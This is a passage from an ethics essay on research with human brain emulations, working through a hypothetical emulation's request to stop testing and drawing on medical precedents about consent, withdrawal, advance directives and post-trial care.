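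All these people survived, so they are more likely to approve of their treatment than those who died would have been. Cowart's case also shows that being glad afterwards doesn't settle whether the doctors acted rightly. This matters even more for an emulation, because a team with enough control over the model might be able to make it glad.

Cowart's doctors had to choose between hurting him and letting him die. Ms A's team can stop the distress without losing the chance of a later recovery, so it has much less excuse for overriding a request to stop. Rubin's case is a reason not to go further and delete the emulation based on an early request.

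In Gerrek's account, Rubin said that dressing changes were excruciating but tolerable, largely because the nurses tried to relieve the pain, played her favourite music and sang with her. An emulation alone in a bare room with an examiner might ask to stop because of how the team is treating it, and a better room would cost very little.

### What people with locked-in syndrome report

Locked-in syndrome leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and, at first, unable to speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. It used a scale from −5 (the worst period of their lives) to +5 (the best period before the illness) for people to rate their lives. Of the 65 people whose answers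 could be analysed, 47 gave a rating of 0 or more, which counted as happy, and 18 gave a negative one. Only four (about 7%) of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it.

Healthy people expect life in a locked-in state to be much worse. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey in which 35.8% said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were locked in, and 38.9% were unsure. So if Ms A writes beforehand that life without speech would be unbearable, the team should take her seriously without assuming her emulation will agree.

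The French figures probably make life with locked-in syndrome look better than it is. Nearly half of those invited didn't reply, and people who skipped the questions about quality of life had more pain than those who answered them. The survey shows only that 47 of the 168 people invited (28%) called themselves happy. Helpers also had to relay many of the answers. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, about half of 51 patients reported pain, and most of those in pain hadn't told clinical staff. An emulation that doesn't complain may likewise need someone to ask it directly whether it is in pain.

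Bruno and colleagues found that people who had been locked in for longer were more often happy. They suggest telling new patients who want to die that they have a good chance of a happy life, and proposing that they wait until their well-being settles, which can take a year. They acknowledge that unhappy patients may die sooner, which could also explain the pattern. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a six-year follow-up of 39 patients in which nearly three-quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life. This supports the more hopeful reading for those who survive.

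A similar delay would be hard to arrange for an emulation. Locked-in patients adapt because they live through the year, but an emulation paused for a year has had no time to adapt. The team would have to run it for a subjective year, possibly against its wishes. Adapting probably also requires memory, and Ms A's emulation would forget and rediscover its condition every few minutes. The survey therefore supports waiting when an emulation can remember and has found some bearable way to live, but gives little reason to keep Ms A's running on day 3.

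Only half of the happy respondents wanted resuscitation if their hearts stopped, which complicates any decision to restart an emulation. Someone can be content with life and still not want to be brought back, so seeming cheerful while running doesn't mean an emulation has agreed to resume after every pause.

### Earlier instructions and present wishes

Suppose Ms A had written "carry on, whatever the emulation says", and the emulation later said "stop this". Whether her instruction should outweigh that request is a version of an old dispute about whether people's earlier instructions should outweigh what they say once they have dementia.

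The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding bad ones, from critical interests, which are interests in living by one's own values. He thought critical interests should take priority when the two conflict, even for someone who can no longer remember those values. His example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin thought doctors should let Margo die if she had earlier asked them to do so once she was in that condition.

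The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Margo's present experiences are what doctors can now improve or spoil. Many people take life as it comes instead of trying to make it a consistent story, and people who sign directives often know little about living with dementia. Dresser would protect Margo as long as Margo still gets something from her life.

In *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) mostly side with Dworkin. They argue that someone with severe dementia hasn't rejected her old values, because she has lost the abilities needed to reconsider them. But they give advance refusals of treatment more force than advance requests for euthanasia, because patients have a right to refuse treatment but no right to be killed.

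Ms A's request to "carry on" is weaker than either, because following it would mean continuing to experiment on someone who objects. Dworkin's followers could say that contributing to science was one of her critical interests, but the team can honour that interest by studying the recordings it already has.

The instruction "Don't run me if I can't speak" is closer to refusing treatment, and the team can comply by pausing the emulation. "Delete me if I can't speak" is closer to a request for euthanasia. On Wijsbek and Nys's view, the team would have no duty to carry it out.

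Their account of identity creates a further problem for applying Ms A's instructions to the emulation. Severe dementia can break nearly every psychological link with the earlier person, so Wijsbek and Nys say that the living human being continues, and the directive can apply to that human being. On a biological view like this one, however, the emulation isn't Ms A, so her directive doesn't apply to it.

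If the emulation is Ms A under a psychological theory of identity, it may still be able to revise her earlier decision. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they lose the ability to plan. An emulation with a poor memory could have all of Ms A's values and decide, correctly, that this experiment no longer serves them. Dresser's side therefore has the better case on day 3, at least for pausing the experiment.

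### The Dutch euthanasia case

The dispute over earlier instructions reached the courts after the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel, in 2016. While she still had capacity, Mrs Cornel had written that she wanted euthanasia if she had to leave her husband for a nursing home. Once there, she cried a lot and told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, she never said yes, and one time she replied that this would be going too far.

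Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting a second drug to induce a coma, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Prosecutors charged Arends, but the district court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. It held that a valid directive can replace a present request, and that a doctor needn't ask a patient who lacks capacity to confirm it. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in April 2020. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019), in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*, report that the euthanasia review committee and the medical disciplinary court had been more critical, mainly because of the directive's wording but also because Arends hadn't talked to her patient about it.

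Wijsbek and Nys support the ruling because Mrs Cornel's directive and her daily misery were both reasons for the same decision. If Ms A asked the team to continue and her emulation asks it to stop, the two requests conflict, so the ruling doesn't help a sponsor that wants to continue.

The case is more useful as a warning about deletion. Mrs Cornel's twenty daily requests may have been about her condition, since she drew back when someone asked her plainly about dying. The team should therefore ask the emulation plainly about dying before treating "stop" as a wish to die. A paused emulation can't even half rise, as Mrs Cornel did, so deleting it without having told it of the plan would go further than putting the sedative in her coffee.

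*Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (Coers, Ronde and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people involved in 14 Dutch cases where a patient with dementia had such a directive. Doctors performed euthanasia in seven of the cases, and only two of those seven patients had lost capacity entirely. One patient wrote "dead" and "gone" on scraps of paper all day but could no longer reflect on the decision as a capacity test requires. In another case, the doctor had agreed with the family beforehand to stop at once if the patient resisted.

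Coers and colleagues also found that doctors and relatives could see different amounts of suffering in the same patient. One woman, whose husband's request had been turned down by a doctor, remembered the remark "But he still dances." At home, he kept falling and spent nights shouting in anguish. In another case, nurses thought the suffering had shifted from the patient to his family. A review of the emulation should therefore cover all its recordings, including the quiet stretches, rather than only the few minutes that someone found most striking.

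### Repairing the fault, or editing out the wish

Doctors don't usually need a delirious patient's consent to treat the infection causing the delirium. Repairing the emulation's memory looks similar, because it could relieve distress and restore the emulation's capacity to decide for itself.

Using treatment to restore capacity has limits, however. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the government may medicate a defendant against his will to make him fit for trial, but only if an important public interest is at stake, the treatment is medically appropriate and likely to work, and nothing less intrusive would work. Repairing an emulation to restore its capacity should meet similar conditions, with the emulation's interests in place of the public's.

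Dutch doctors described an even closer case in 2004. A man with severe Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his brain that let him move but also made him manic. With the current off, he had the capacity to decide about his treatment but was badly disabled. The doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted, rather than relying on consent given while he was manic. He chose to live with it on, in a psychiatric hospital, and they followed his decision. An emulation team should likewise look for a state in which the emulation can judge the repair, and ask it then.

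Sometimes a repair is the only way to reach that state. The proxy and the advocate would then have to approve it without the emulation's consent. Repair is itself an experiment, and Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Carl Shulman's warning that experimental alterations would probably leave emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Even a successful repair could make the emulation more miserable, because it might remember for the first time where it is and what it has lost.

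Changing the wish itself raises a different problem. In Bradley and Saad's story, engineers delete Emma's belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful brainwashing because it bypasses how she normally forms beliefs, and they think any consent she later gives because of it is morally objectionable. An emulation whose makers had removed its wish to stop would be in the same position, and even its cheerful agreement to continue would show only that the editing had worked.

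In practice, repairing an emulation can be hard to separate from removing its wish to be stopped, because the repair may remove the wish as a side effect. One test is whether the team would have made the same repair if the emulation had been happy. Restoring synapses that are visible in the scan images but missing from the emulation passes this test, while correcting a vague "excess of negative mood" found only after the emulation complained does not.

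Mood is the hard case, since a modelling error could cause despair. The team could correct a mood fault if it has evidence from the scan or from recordings of Ms A, and should aim for her usual mood, not contentment. It should keep the saved state from before the repair and tell the emulation afterwards what was changed. If the only available change would work by making the emulation stop minding, the team shouldn't make it.

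### Ms A's emulation, hour by hour

In this invented example, an emulation is trying for the third time to repeat five words when it says "stop this" at 10:14 on day 3. The advocate pauses the run four seconds later. An engineer thinks the speech model is looping. He may be right, but he can check the recordings just as well while the emulation is paused. The system saves the emulation's state and locks every saved state against deletion.

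By 11:14 the proxy, the monitoring committee and the review board have the recording. The team is not allowed to restart the emulation or load an earlier state. Everyone who was in the room writes down what they think the emulation meant before hearing anyone else's opinion.

In the afternoon, the advocate's analyst finds no loop. Before the request, the emulation had twice asked for Ms A's husband, and the examiner had returned to the word list both times. An independent neurologist compares its performance with recordings of Ms A from shortly before her death and finds that the slurring matches but the forgetting doesn't. *Euthanasia in Dementia* describes a similar role in Dutch medical guidance, which recommends that a second expert check the patient's capacity, the diagnosis and whether doctors have overlooked other treatments.

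By 18:00 they agree that the emulation was asking to stop at least the test and probably the session. The board permanently ends the word-list tests. Nobody can tell whether the emulation also wanted its condition or its existence to end.

At 10:00 the next day, the proxy and the advocate allow one restart of up to five minutes, at normal speed, to ask the emulation about its request to be stopped. They choose the state saved at the pause. An earlier state would probably be calmer, but it would not have made the request. The examiner has gone, music is playing, and a woman Ms A knew is sitting in the simulated room. A card beside her reads "You are safe. Your memory is faulty. Look left for yes."

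She asks whether it wanted the test to stop, and it looks left. She asks whether it would like to rest, and it looks left again. She reverses the second question, asking whether it would rather stay awake, and it looks right. When she asks whether it wants help with its memory, it says, "What's wrong with my memory?" and begins to panic. The advocate pauses the run after 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

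The emulation has now made two simple choices that the team can follow. It hasn't shown that it can consent to a repair, and it hasn't asked to die. Since it has said it wants to rest, the team has no reason to run it again until something changes.

Over the next three weeks, the analyst traces the forgetting to synapses that the reconstruction software missed in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The synapses are clearly visible in the images, so the team would have corrected the fault in a contented emulation too. The team first tests the correction on animal emulations, and the proxy and the advocate approve it on day 27, within the 30-day limit. The team applies it to the paused state instead of rebuilding the emulation from the scan, because a rebuilt emulation would lose everything that happened on days 1 to 3.

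If the repair fails, the team pauses the emulation again and sets a new date, but doesn't automatically make a second attempt. If it works, the same woman tells the emulation that it asked to stop, that the team altered its memory without its consent, and that an unaltered saved state still exists. She asks what it wants now, over several short conversations and with the full capacity interview. If it says "stop this" again, the team pauses it again, since the request can no longer be explained by forgetting.

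## The right to withdraw when leaving could mean ceasing to exist

Suppose the repair works. Ms A's emulation can now follow a conversation from one day to the next, and it passes the full capacity interview. It likes the music and the visits from Ms A's husband, but it is tired of being tested. It tells the advocate that it wants to leave the study and go on living.

On day 3, people doubted the emulation's capacity to decide, but nobody doubts it this time. Withdrawal is difficult because the emulation runs on the sponsor's computer and may have nowhere else to run, whereas a biological participant who leaves a trial goes home.

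### A right that assumes somewhere to go

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to tell people that they can withdraw consent "at any time without reprisal", and withdrawing must never affect the standard of care they receive. Under the Common Rule (eCFR), subjects may stop whenever they like, and researchers may not penalise them for it or take away benefits to which they are "otherwise entitled".

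In *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010) point out that withholding a benefit penalises people only if they were entitled to it, just as someone who quits a job can't expect to keep drawing a salary. They conclude that a team may stop providing an experimental treatment once a participant withdraws. That is reasonable in a drug trial, but in an emulation study the experimental treatment is running the participant. A sponsor could accept the emulation's withdrawal, switch off the computer and claim to have imposed no penalty.

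The argument works for drug trials because patients who leave fall back on the life and medical care they would have had anyway. The emulation has nothing to fall back on, because the sponsor started it and the scan destroyed the only brain in which Ms A could have gone on living. A sponsor may decline to start an emulation, but once it is running, the sponsor is not entitled to shut it down for refusing to take part in research.

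If an emulation's only alternative to more tests is being switched off, its agreement to them is weak evidence of voluntary consent. The Common Rule requires researchers to seek consent in circumstances that minimise coercion, and this arrangement seems extremely coercive.

### Whether anyone can sign the right away

A sponsor might try to avoid the problem by asking Ms A, or later the emulation, to give up the right to withdraw. Philosophers disagree about whether research participants can give it up. Sarah Edwards argued in 2005 that people who were free to refuse a study may still be obliged to finish it once they join, and that researchers may sometimes attach conditions to leaving.

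Chwang (2008), in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that participants may sometimes waive the right to withdraw altogether. He imagines a safe but very expensive drug that raises blood oxygen. Each participant takes it and wears a clip on one finger for five minutes. The researcher needs every result, so the study can go ahead only if everyone promises to keep the clip on. Forbidding that promise would deprive participants of a study they want to join. Chwang thinks it would also restrict their autonomy, because people can trade a right for something they value more.

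Terrance McConnell defended the opposite view in 2010. He holds that the right to withdraw is inalienable, which means that a participant's earlier agreement to stay can't justify keeping them in the study.

Even Chwang's argument offers little support to an emulation's sponsor. He concedes that the right to withdraw may be inalienable in a study that lasts for the participants' whole lives and severely restricts what they can do, because joining it would resemble selling oneself into slavery, though he adds that such a study would be impermissible anyway. An emulation study with no way out would closely resemble such a study, since the sponsor controls where the emulation is, whom it meets and how long it runs. Chwang also doubts that researchers could pressure people into waiving the right, because most participants can live comfortably without joining a study, but he makes an exception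 for people whose last hope is the trial.

Schaefer and Wertheimer take a position between Chwang's and McConnell's. They treat withdrawal as a right that institutions should grant for several practical reasons:

- Researchers know far more about a study than participants do.
- Participants can't reliably predict how unpleasant it will be.
- Researchers can recruit spare participants in case some leave, but participants have no similar way to spread their risk.
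- People's bodies deserve special protection.
- The public needs to trust research.

Most of these reasons are unusually strong for an emulation. The exception is the protection of the body, which would not literally apply because Schaefer and Wertheimer limit it to flesh and bone. However, they don't consider any one reason essential, and a team that can alter the emulation's memories has more intimate access to it than any surgeon has to a patient.

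A harmless study could perhaps charge people for leaving, for example by taking a deposit and returning it after they complete three questionnaires. An emulation could reasonably agree to a similar small bargain, such as finishing a questionnaire in return for a concert, but the sponsor should never make continuing to run the emulation part of the bargain.

### What pig organs show about limits

Transplanting animal organs into people is one area where researchers have seriously considered limiting the right to withdraw. David Bennett, for example, received a pig heart in 2022. American policy calls for lifelong monitoring of recipients because an animal virus could infect them and then spread to others. Monique Spillman and Robert Sade argued in 2007 that recipients should have to explicitly waive the right to withdraw. Rodger and colleagues report in *Xenograft recipients and the right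 to withdraw from a clinical trial* that several scholars would suspend the right on public health grounds. In *Existing Ethical Tensions in Xenotransplantation*, Johnson thinks that lifelong surveillance and warning recipients' close contacts conflict with the rights of research subjects, and counts this among the reasons not to pursue such transplants.

The reason for monitoring these patients is to protect other people from infection. That doesn't justify making anyone stay in an experiment because the results would be useful. Similarly, if there were a real risk that thieves would copy an emulation or that it would endanger others, a sponsor could insist on security checks before it moved to another computer, but couldn't use that risk as a reason to continue the memory tests.

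### Barney Clark's key

In December 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah gave Barney Clark, a 61-year-old retired dentist, a permanent artificial heart. Hoses connected him to an air compressor for the remaining 112 days of his life. His doctors gave him a key that could switch the compressor off, but he never used it.

The philosopher James Rachels discussed the case in his 1983 essay *Barney Clark's Key*. If Clark had turned the key, people could have described it as suicide or as refusing further treatment. The difference matters to anyone who thinks patients may refuse treatment but may not kill themselves. Rachels had argued since 1975 that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die. On that view, which description people choose matters very little, and the important question is whether Clark would have had good reasons to turn the key. An emulation would raise the same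 dispute, because its computer could count as its life support or as its body.

Clark's key is a good model for one part of the right to withdraw, because he didn't need to persuade anyone before using it. An emulation with capacity should have a similar control that pauses it immediately. This control would be weaker than Clark's in one respect, because a team could restart a paused emulation, whereas nobody could have revived Clark a year later to continue the study. The control therefore protects the emulation only if the team has to follow the emulation's instructions about when, if ever, to restart it.

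The key also gave Clark only one way out, which was to die. An emulation with no other option has a right to die but not a right to withdraw from the research.

### Patient R and two questions about consent

Patient R had the opposite problem. She had epilepsy, and a brain implant warned her of seizures in time to take medication. When the trial ended, she lost the implant against her wishes. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) quotes her description of it as "a part of me".

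Zhao and Lin, who study law in China, use her case to separate two questions:

1. When the participant signed the form, did she give informed and voluntary consent to having the device implanted and later removed?
2. Once the device has become part of how she thinks and acts, does her consent to its removal still have the same authority?

They think the answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no. They argue partly that nobody can know beforehand what it is like to live with such an implant. They acknowledge that the same is true of childbirth or a mastectomy, but add that a brain implant connects directly to the nervous system, and that after long use a person may depend on it and stop experiencing it as a tool. In an interview study of nine users, one woman said of a robotic arm that "it became my arm". Such a person agreed to give up a piece of equipment,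 but removal would now take away something she experiences as part of herself.

Zhao and Lin accept that a participant's original consent remains valid after she changes her mind, and that it still covers the surgery, its risks and the collection of data. If she promised to give the device back, she might seem to owe it, but they argue that her earlier consent doesn't conclusively settle whether doctors may remove it. A competent patient's present wishes normally outweigh her earlier instructions, and nobody should presume that she is less competent just because living with the implant changed what she wants.

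This seems right, but it makes Zhao and Lin's claims about the self less important than they suggest. A competent patient can refuse an operation to remove an implant even if she regards it as a gadget. Whether the implant feels like part of her matters more for judging how much its removal would hurt her and what researchers should do to help her keep it. Zhao and Lin admit that the evidence on that is thin, and they selected the interview studies because these dealt directly with users' experiences.

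Zhao and Lin propose separating withdrawal from research from consent to the device's removal. The consent form would give a planned removal date and promise a fresh decision, rather than state that the device will come out when the study ends. That decision would take into account the participant's wishes, her safety and whether anyone can maintain the device. If it had become part of her, doctors would normally leave it in unless it posed a serious health risk that they couldn't manage. They also note that budgets can influence such decisions. The Chinese province of Hubei lists a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant but has no matching arrangement for keeping one, which may make removal the default.

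The same separation would help Ms A's emulation even more. Doctors must operate to remove an implant, so a patient's right to refuse surgery gives her some protection, but an engineer can switch off an emulation without touching anyone. Patient R also survived her loss, whereas switching off the emulation would stop everything it thinks and feels. Withdrawal should therefore end only the research, and the sponsor should need separate consent to pause or delete the emulation.

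Zhao and Lin would allow removal if long-term support proved impossible. For an emulation, the equivalent should be a pause rather than deletion, which would rule out any later rescue.

### Four ways to leave

An emulation that withdraws could choose among these options:

| Option | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Live on without experiments | The team ends all tests and research recording. It keeps only the monitoring needed for safety and repairs, and the emulation keeps its visitors and surroundings. |
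| Move to another host | The new host accepts the same duties in writing, has no claim on the emulation's work, and has already run an animal emulation on the same system. |
| Pause with a restart date | The emulation chooses the date, or an event such as a successful repair with a latest date attached. It also says whom it wants to see when it wakes. |
| Be deleted | The emulation has full capacity, has received a real offer of the other three options, and repeats the request over time to assessors from outside the study. |

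By default, an emulation that withdraws should be kept running without further experiments, because this is closest to what happens when other participants leave. Who pays to keep it running is a separate problem. The emulation can be asked why it is leaving, since the answer could reveal a fault or mistreatment. Schaefer and Wertheimer think asking does not violate the right to withdraw, but they warn that persuasion can turn into bullying when one side has more knowledge and status. The advocate should therefore do the asking, and the team should not try to change the emulation's mind.

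Moving an emulation to another host requires care, because a computer normally moves a file by copying it and then erasing the original. If both versions ran during the move, there would be two emulations, and erasing one could end a life. The old host should pause the emulation, transfer the saved state and check that it arrived intact before the new host restarts the emulation. The old host should briefly keep its own saved state, unused, in case the new one fails, and then destroy it.

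The emulation should be able to set the terms of a pause, including unusual ones such as "wake me for my niece's wedding". A pause with no set end should be available only if the emulation asks for one after hearing that it might never wake.

Deletion needs a waiting period, say 30 days, and the emulation has to run during it because it can't reconsider while paused. If running is unpleasant, it could spend the month in short sessions, though assessors would then have less evidence that its wish was stable. If it hesitates, assessors should follow Zhao and Lin's advice on ambivalence and offer time and counselling instead of treating it as incapable. The law may also forbid deletion or not address it, so a board couldn't promise this option in every country.

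### Recordings and saved states

People who leave a trial usually can't withdraw the data already collected from them. According to a 2008 notice from OHRP, the US office that oversees the protection of research subjects, FDA guidance requires data collected before a withdrawal to stay in the trial database, because removing them would undermine the science. OHRP's own draft guidance let researchers continue analysing identifiable information they already had. Schaefer and Wertheimer write that the reasons for letting people leave a study don't automatically justify letting them take back their data, although privacy might be a separate reason to do so.

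This works reasonably well for recordings of Ms A's emulation. The team could keep analysing the emulation's test scores and the brain activity recorded during tests. Otherwise, a study with one participant could lose all its findings, including evidence that would protect later emulations. The emulation should still be able to remove private conversations that had nothing to do with the research.

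Saved states differ from other data because someone can run them. If they counted as data already collected, the sponsor could load one from before the emulation withdrew and resume testing on a participant who had never asked to leave. A withdrawal must therefore cover every earlier saved state, including backups. Nobody should run these states for research or search them for memories, and control of them should pass from the research team to the trust that pays the advocate.

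The sponsor also has to know where every saved state is. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) discusses a similar difficulty with stem cell lines, which laboratories can multiply indefinitely, turn into other products and send around the world. By the time a donor changes their mind, it may be impractical to get everything back. The only reliable solution for saved states is not to distribute them.

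### When copies disagree

Ms A can forbid copying, and the staged schedule doesn't allow it. But copies might still exist because of an accident, a theft or a later study. If one wants to leave and another wants to stay, a sponsor might ask whether losing one of two nearly identical emulations matters.

The physicist Adrian Kent examines the value of copies in *Replication Ethics* (2019). He imagines a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains can be scanned just before they die. Programmers can either run one emulation of each of N people or run N identical emulations of one of them, Alice. Every emulation lives a good life on an isolated computer, and none knows about the others. If each life has value V and values add up, both choices are worth N × V, and running Alice N times is better because it needs only one scan.

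Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. He describes two alternative views. On the first, which he calls replication futility, repeating Alice's life adds nothing. On the weaker view, replication inferiority, each repetition adds something, but less than a different person's life would. He then argues that nearly identical copies should also add very little, because tiny differences can't change much. If an exact repeat of Alice's life is worthless, it doesn't become valuable because one pixel in her field of vision is briefly a slightly different shade.

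A sponsor can't justify deleting the copy that wants to leave by saying that its near-double will carry on. The small differences in Kent's example have no lasting consequences, whereas two copies that disagree about leaving are about to live very different lives. Kent is also comparing lives that someone might create, and he doesn't discuss consent. A second copy may have added little value when the team started it, but that doesn't entitle anyone to end it over its objections. Kent also warns that people could use measures of similarity to dehumanise groups they dislike.

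Kent's argument is a more serious challenge to the earlier formula for exposure, which multiplies subjective time by the number of copies. If six identical copies are terrified for ten minutes, the formula gives 60 minutes of terror. If exact repetition adds no further harm, the total is only ten. Kent discusses good lives, not suffering, and says he has no fully satisfactory answer even for those. A board should count all 60 minutes, because counting ten would let a sponsor repeat a painful test on identical copies without increasing the recorded exposure.

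Each copy should decide for itself whether to withdraw. A majority vote would be unfair, since the sponsor could win it by starting more copies from the saved state of a cooperative one. One copy's consent to further tests shouldn't count as another's, however recently they separated.

Saved states from before the split are part of both copies' pasts, so they need a separate rule. Suppose one copy asks for deletion and the other wants to live. Destroying every shared saved state might leave the second copy without a backup, but keeping them would let someone restart the first. The team should make a new saved state of the copy that wants to live, check that it works, and then destroy the shared ones. If that copy needs an older state for a repair, the trust should keep that state locked and allow its use only for the repair.

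### A model withdrawal clause

Under the Common Rule, a consent form should, when appropriate, explain the consequences of withdrawing, the procedure for ending participation in an orderly way, and the circumstances in which researchers may end it without the participant's consent. Ms A should see the following clause before she signs her form, and the advocate should go through it with the emulation as soon as the emulation can understand it.

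> You may leave this study at any time, for any reason or none, by telling your advocate or anyone on the team, or by using your own pause control. Leaving ends the research, but it does not permit anyone to pause you, delete you, slow you down or take away your visitors. No one may offer you continued running in exchange for more tests. You may choose to live on without experiments, move to another approved host, pause until a date or event that you name, or ask for deletion. If you don't choose, you will live on without experiments. If you use your pause control, we will restart you only as your instructions allow. If you leave none, your advocate and proxy will decide when to wake you and ask what you want. If you ask for deletion, assessors from outside the study will talk to you at least twice over 30 days, and you may change your mind at any point. We will tell you now if the law prevents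 us from deleting you at your request. We may keep and analyse research recordings made before you left, but you may ask us to erase private conversations. We will not run your saved states or search them for memories, and we will give control of them to your trust. If there are copies of you, each decides for itself, and no copy can consent to research on your behalf. We may end the study without your agreement, for example if the review board orders it, but you will then have the same choices as if you had left. If nobody can keep you running, we will pause you and will not delete you without your consent. Nothing that you or the volunteer signed earlier can take these rights away.

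## What is owed to the emulation after the study ends

Suppose Ms A's emulation stays in the study until the last test, the team publishes its results, and the research money runs out. The emulation is still running, enjoys its visitors and has not asked to be shut down, so someone has to keep paying for the computer.

### What the Declaration of Helsinki requires

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a clinical trial begins, for participants to keep receiving any intervention they still need that the trial identifies as "beneficial and reasonably safe". The researchers, a health system or a government may provide it. Researchers must tell participants about these arrangements before asking for consent, and only an ethics committee can approve an exception.

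Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, point out that the Declaration doesn't say how beneficial the intervention has to be, how long access must last or who should take the lead in providing it. The question of benefit is the most serious for an emulation, because the intervention is running it. If the emulation is impaired, the sponsor could say that the trial never showed running it to be beneficial, so the most damaged emulations would be owed the least. Another clause of the Declaration partly answers this by requiring both compensation and treatment for participants harmed by the research, since the team can't treat an emulation it has deleted.

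National laws require less than the Declaration of Helsinki. British rules in force since 28 April 2026 require medicine trials to follow the Declaration's principles but, according to the official guidance, *Declaration of Helsinki and Clinical Trial Regulations alignment*, don't make post-trial access a legal obligation. American research regulations barely cover what happens after a study. Saver and Saver explain that once a study is over, a review board can do little except threaten to reject the same team's future proposals. The board should therefore make sure the money is in place before the first run.

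Suing the sponsor hasn't worked well either. In the mid-2000s the drug company Amgen ended its trials of a treatment for Parkinson's disease, and participants who believed it was helping them sued to make Amgen keep supplying it. Their consent form mentioned a further 24 months of treatment. The courts ruled that the form was an agreement with the investigators, and that Amgen had promised the participants nothing. Ms A's sponsor should therefore sign the promise of aftercare itself, and her advocate should be able to enforce it.

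### When the company stops supporting an implant

The American company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant that worked with a camera in a pair of glasses to give blind people crude vision. It cost about $150,000 before surgery and training, according to the BBC's *Bionic eyes*, and about 350 people had one. The company discontinued it in 2019. Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* reports that in March 2020 the company stopped offering upgrades and announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees.

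That November, a user named Jeroen Perk lost all the vision the implant had given him when the video processor he wore at his waist broke. The company couldn't help, and he found spare parts only by asking other patients and doctors. Another user, Ross Doerr, said in a recording played by Science Friday that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise".

Other companies have left far more people without support. Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land* describes the bankruptcy of Nuvectra, whose spinal implants relieved chronic pain in 3,000 people. When Autonomic Technologies ran out of money in 2019, more than 700 people lost access to the software that controlled their headache implants. One of them, an electrical engineer, has kept his implant working with great effort.

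Limited support can also leave people without a usable device. Saver and Saver describe a trial of brain implants for depression that found no average benefit after six months, although 44 participants thought they had benefited and asked to keep their implants. The sponsor had agreed to pay for rechargeable batteries, but not for maintenance or further surgery, which some participants couldn't afford. An emulation would be in the same position if its sponsor donated a computer but didn't arrange for anyone to maintain it.

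*Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) argues that grant applicants should budget for support after the trial. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already requires a long-term care plan for some grants. In an international survey cited in the paper, 88% of investigators said they had included post-trial plans in their submissions to review boards. Yet the paper also says that participants almost always lose access to maintenance once a trial ends, so many of these plans may have little funding.

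Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, in *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* (2025), introduced the word "neuroabandonment" for the problem. According to Russo, they want manufacturers to draw up an exit plan from the outset, and they think shared technical standards would make it easier for one company to take over from another. UNB reports that one American effort to address the problem stalled in 2025 when the Trump administration cancelled hundreds of NIH grants, including the lead researcher's. An operation to replace a battery can cost more than $15,000, and insurers usually don't pay for it when the device is experimental.

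Some advice for implant trials would be harmful here. An NIH working group considers it good practice to offer participants continued financial support if they join a follow-on study. For an emulation, this would make staying alive conditional on more tests, which Ms A's withdrawal clause forbids. Experts at a Royal Society summit suggested helping former participants get the standard treatment for their condition instead, but that wouldn't help an emulation that has lost its computer.

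### Patients with no prospect of a cure

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg discusses his rule of treating a human emulation like a human patient. Under this rule, a team could not switch off an aware emulation merely because it was damaged and no longer useful to research. BioEdge quotes a warning that this would lead to a growing number of emulation "patients" whom nobody can cure.

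The analogy permits shutting down some emulations, since doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who has refused it or whom it can no longer benefit. A model that shows only seizure-like activity might not qualify for protection. But before its repair, Ms A's emulation resembled a ventilator-dependent patient with severe amnesia, and a hospital couldn't switch off that patient's ventilator to save money. Sandberg's argument seems right to me for an emulation that is aware and benefits from being alive.

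His warning is also realistic. The number of patients in a hospital ward stays roughly the same because patients recover or die, but emulations don't die of old age. If a programme made five attempts a year and two of them produced impaired emulations each year, it would have 40 impaired emulations after 20 years.

One reply is to store flawed emulations until someone can repair them. Storage is cheap and prevents further suffering, though Live Science reports uncertainty about whether researchers may store a flawed emulation while they try to make a better version. As a general policy, storage does not oblige anyone to repair the emulations. Second Sight moved on to a new brain implant while the Argus users were still waiting for help. Emulation researchers will have newer and better scans to work on, and the oldest emulations will be the hardest to repair and the least interesting. Some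 faults may never be repairable, because no later method can recover a memory lost before the scan.

Storage also doesn't help a forgetful emulation that enjoys its days. Only emulations that ask for storage, or whose suffering nobody can relieve, should be stored. Each stored emulation should have its own repair budget, and independent experts should report every few years on whether a repair is still likely. If they conclude that it isn't, the proxy and the advocate should consider whether the emulation could have a bearable life with the fault, perhaps in simpler surroundings. Without these safeguards, an emulation stored "until repair is possible" could be left in storage forever.

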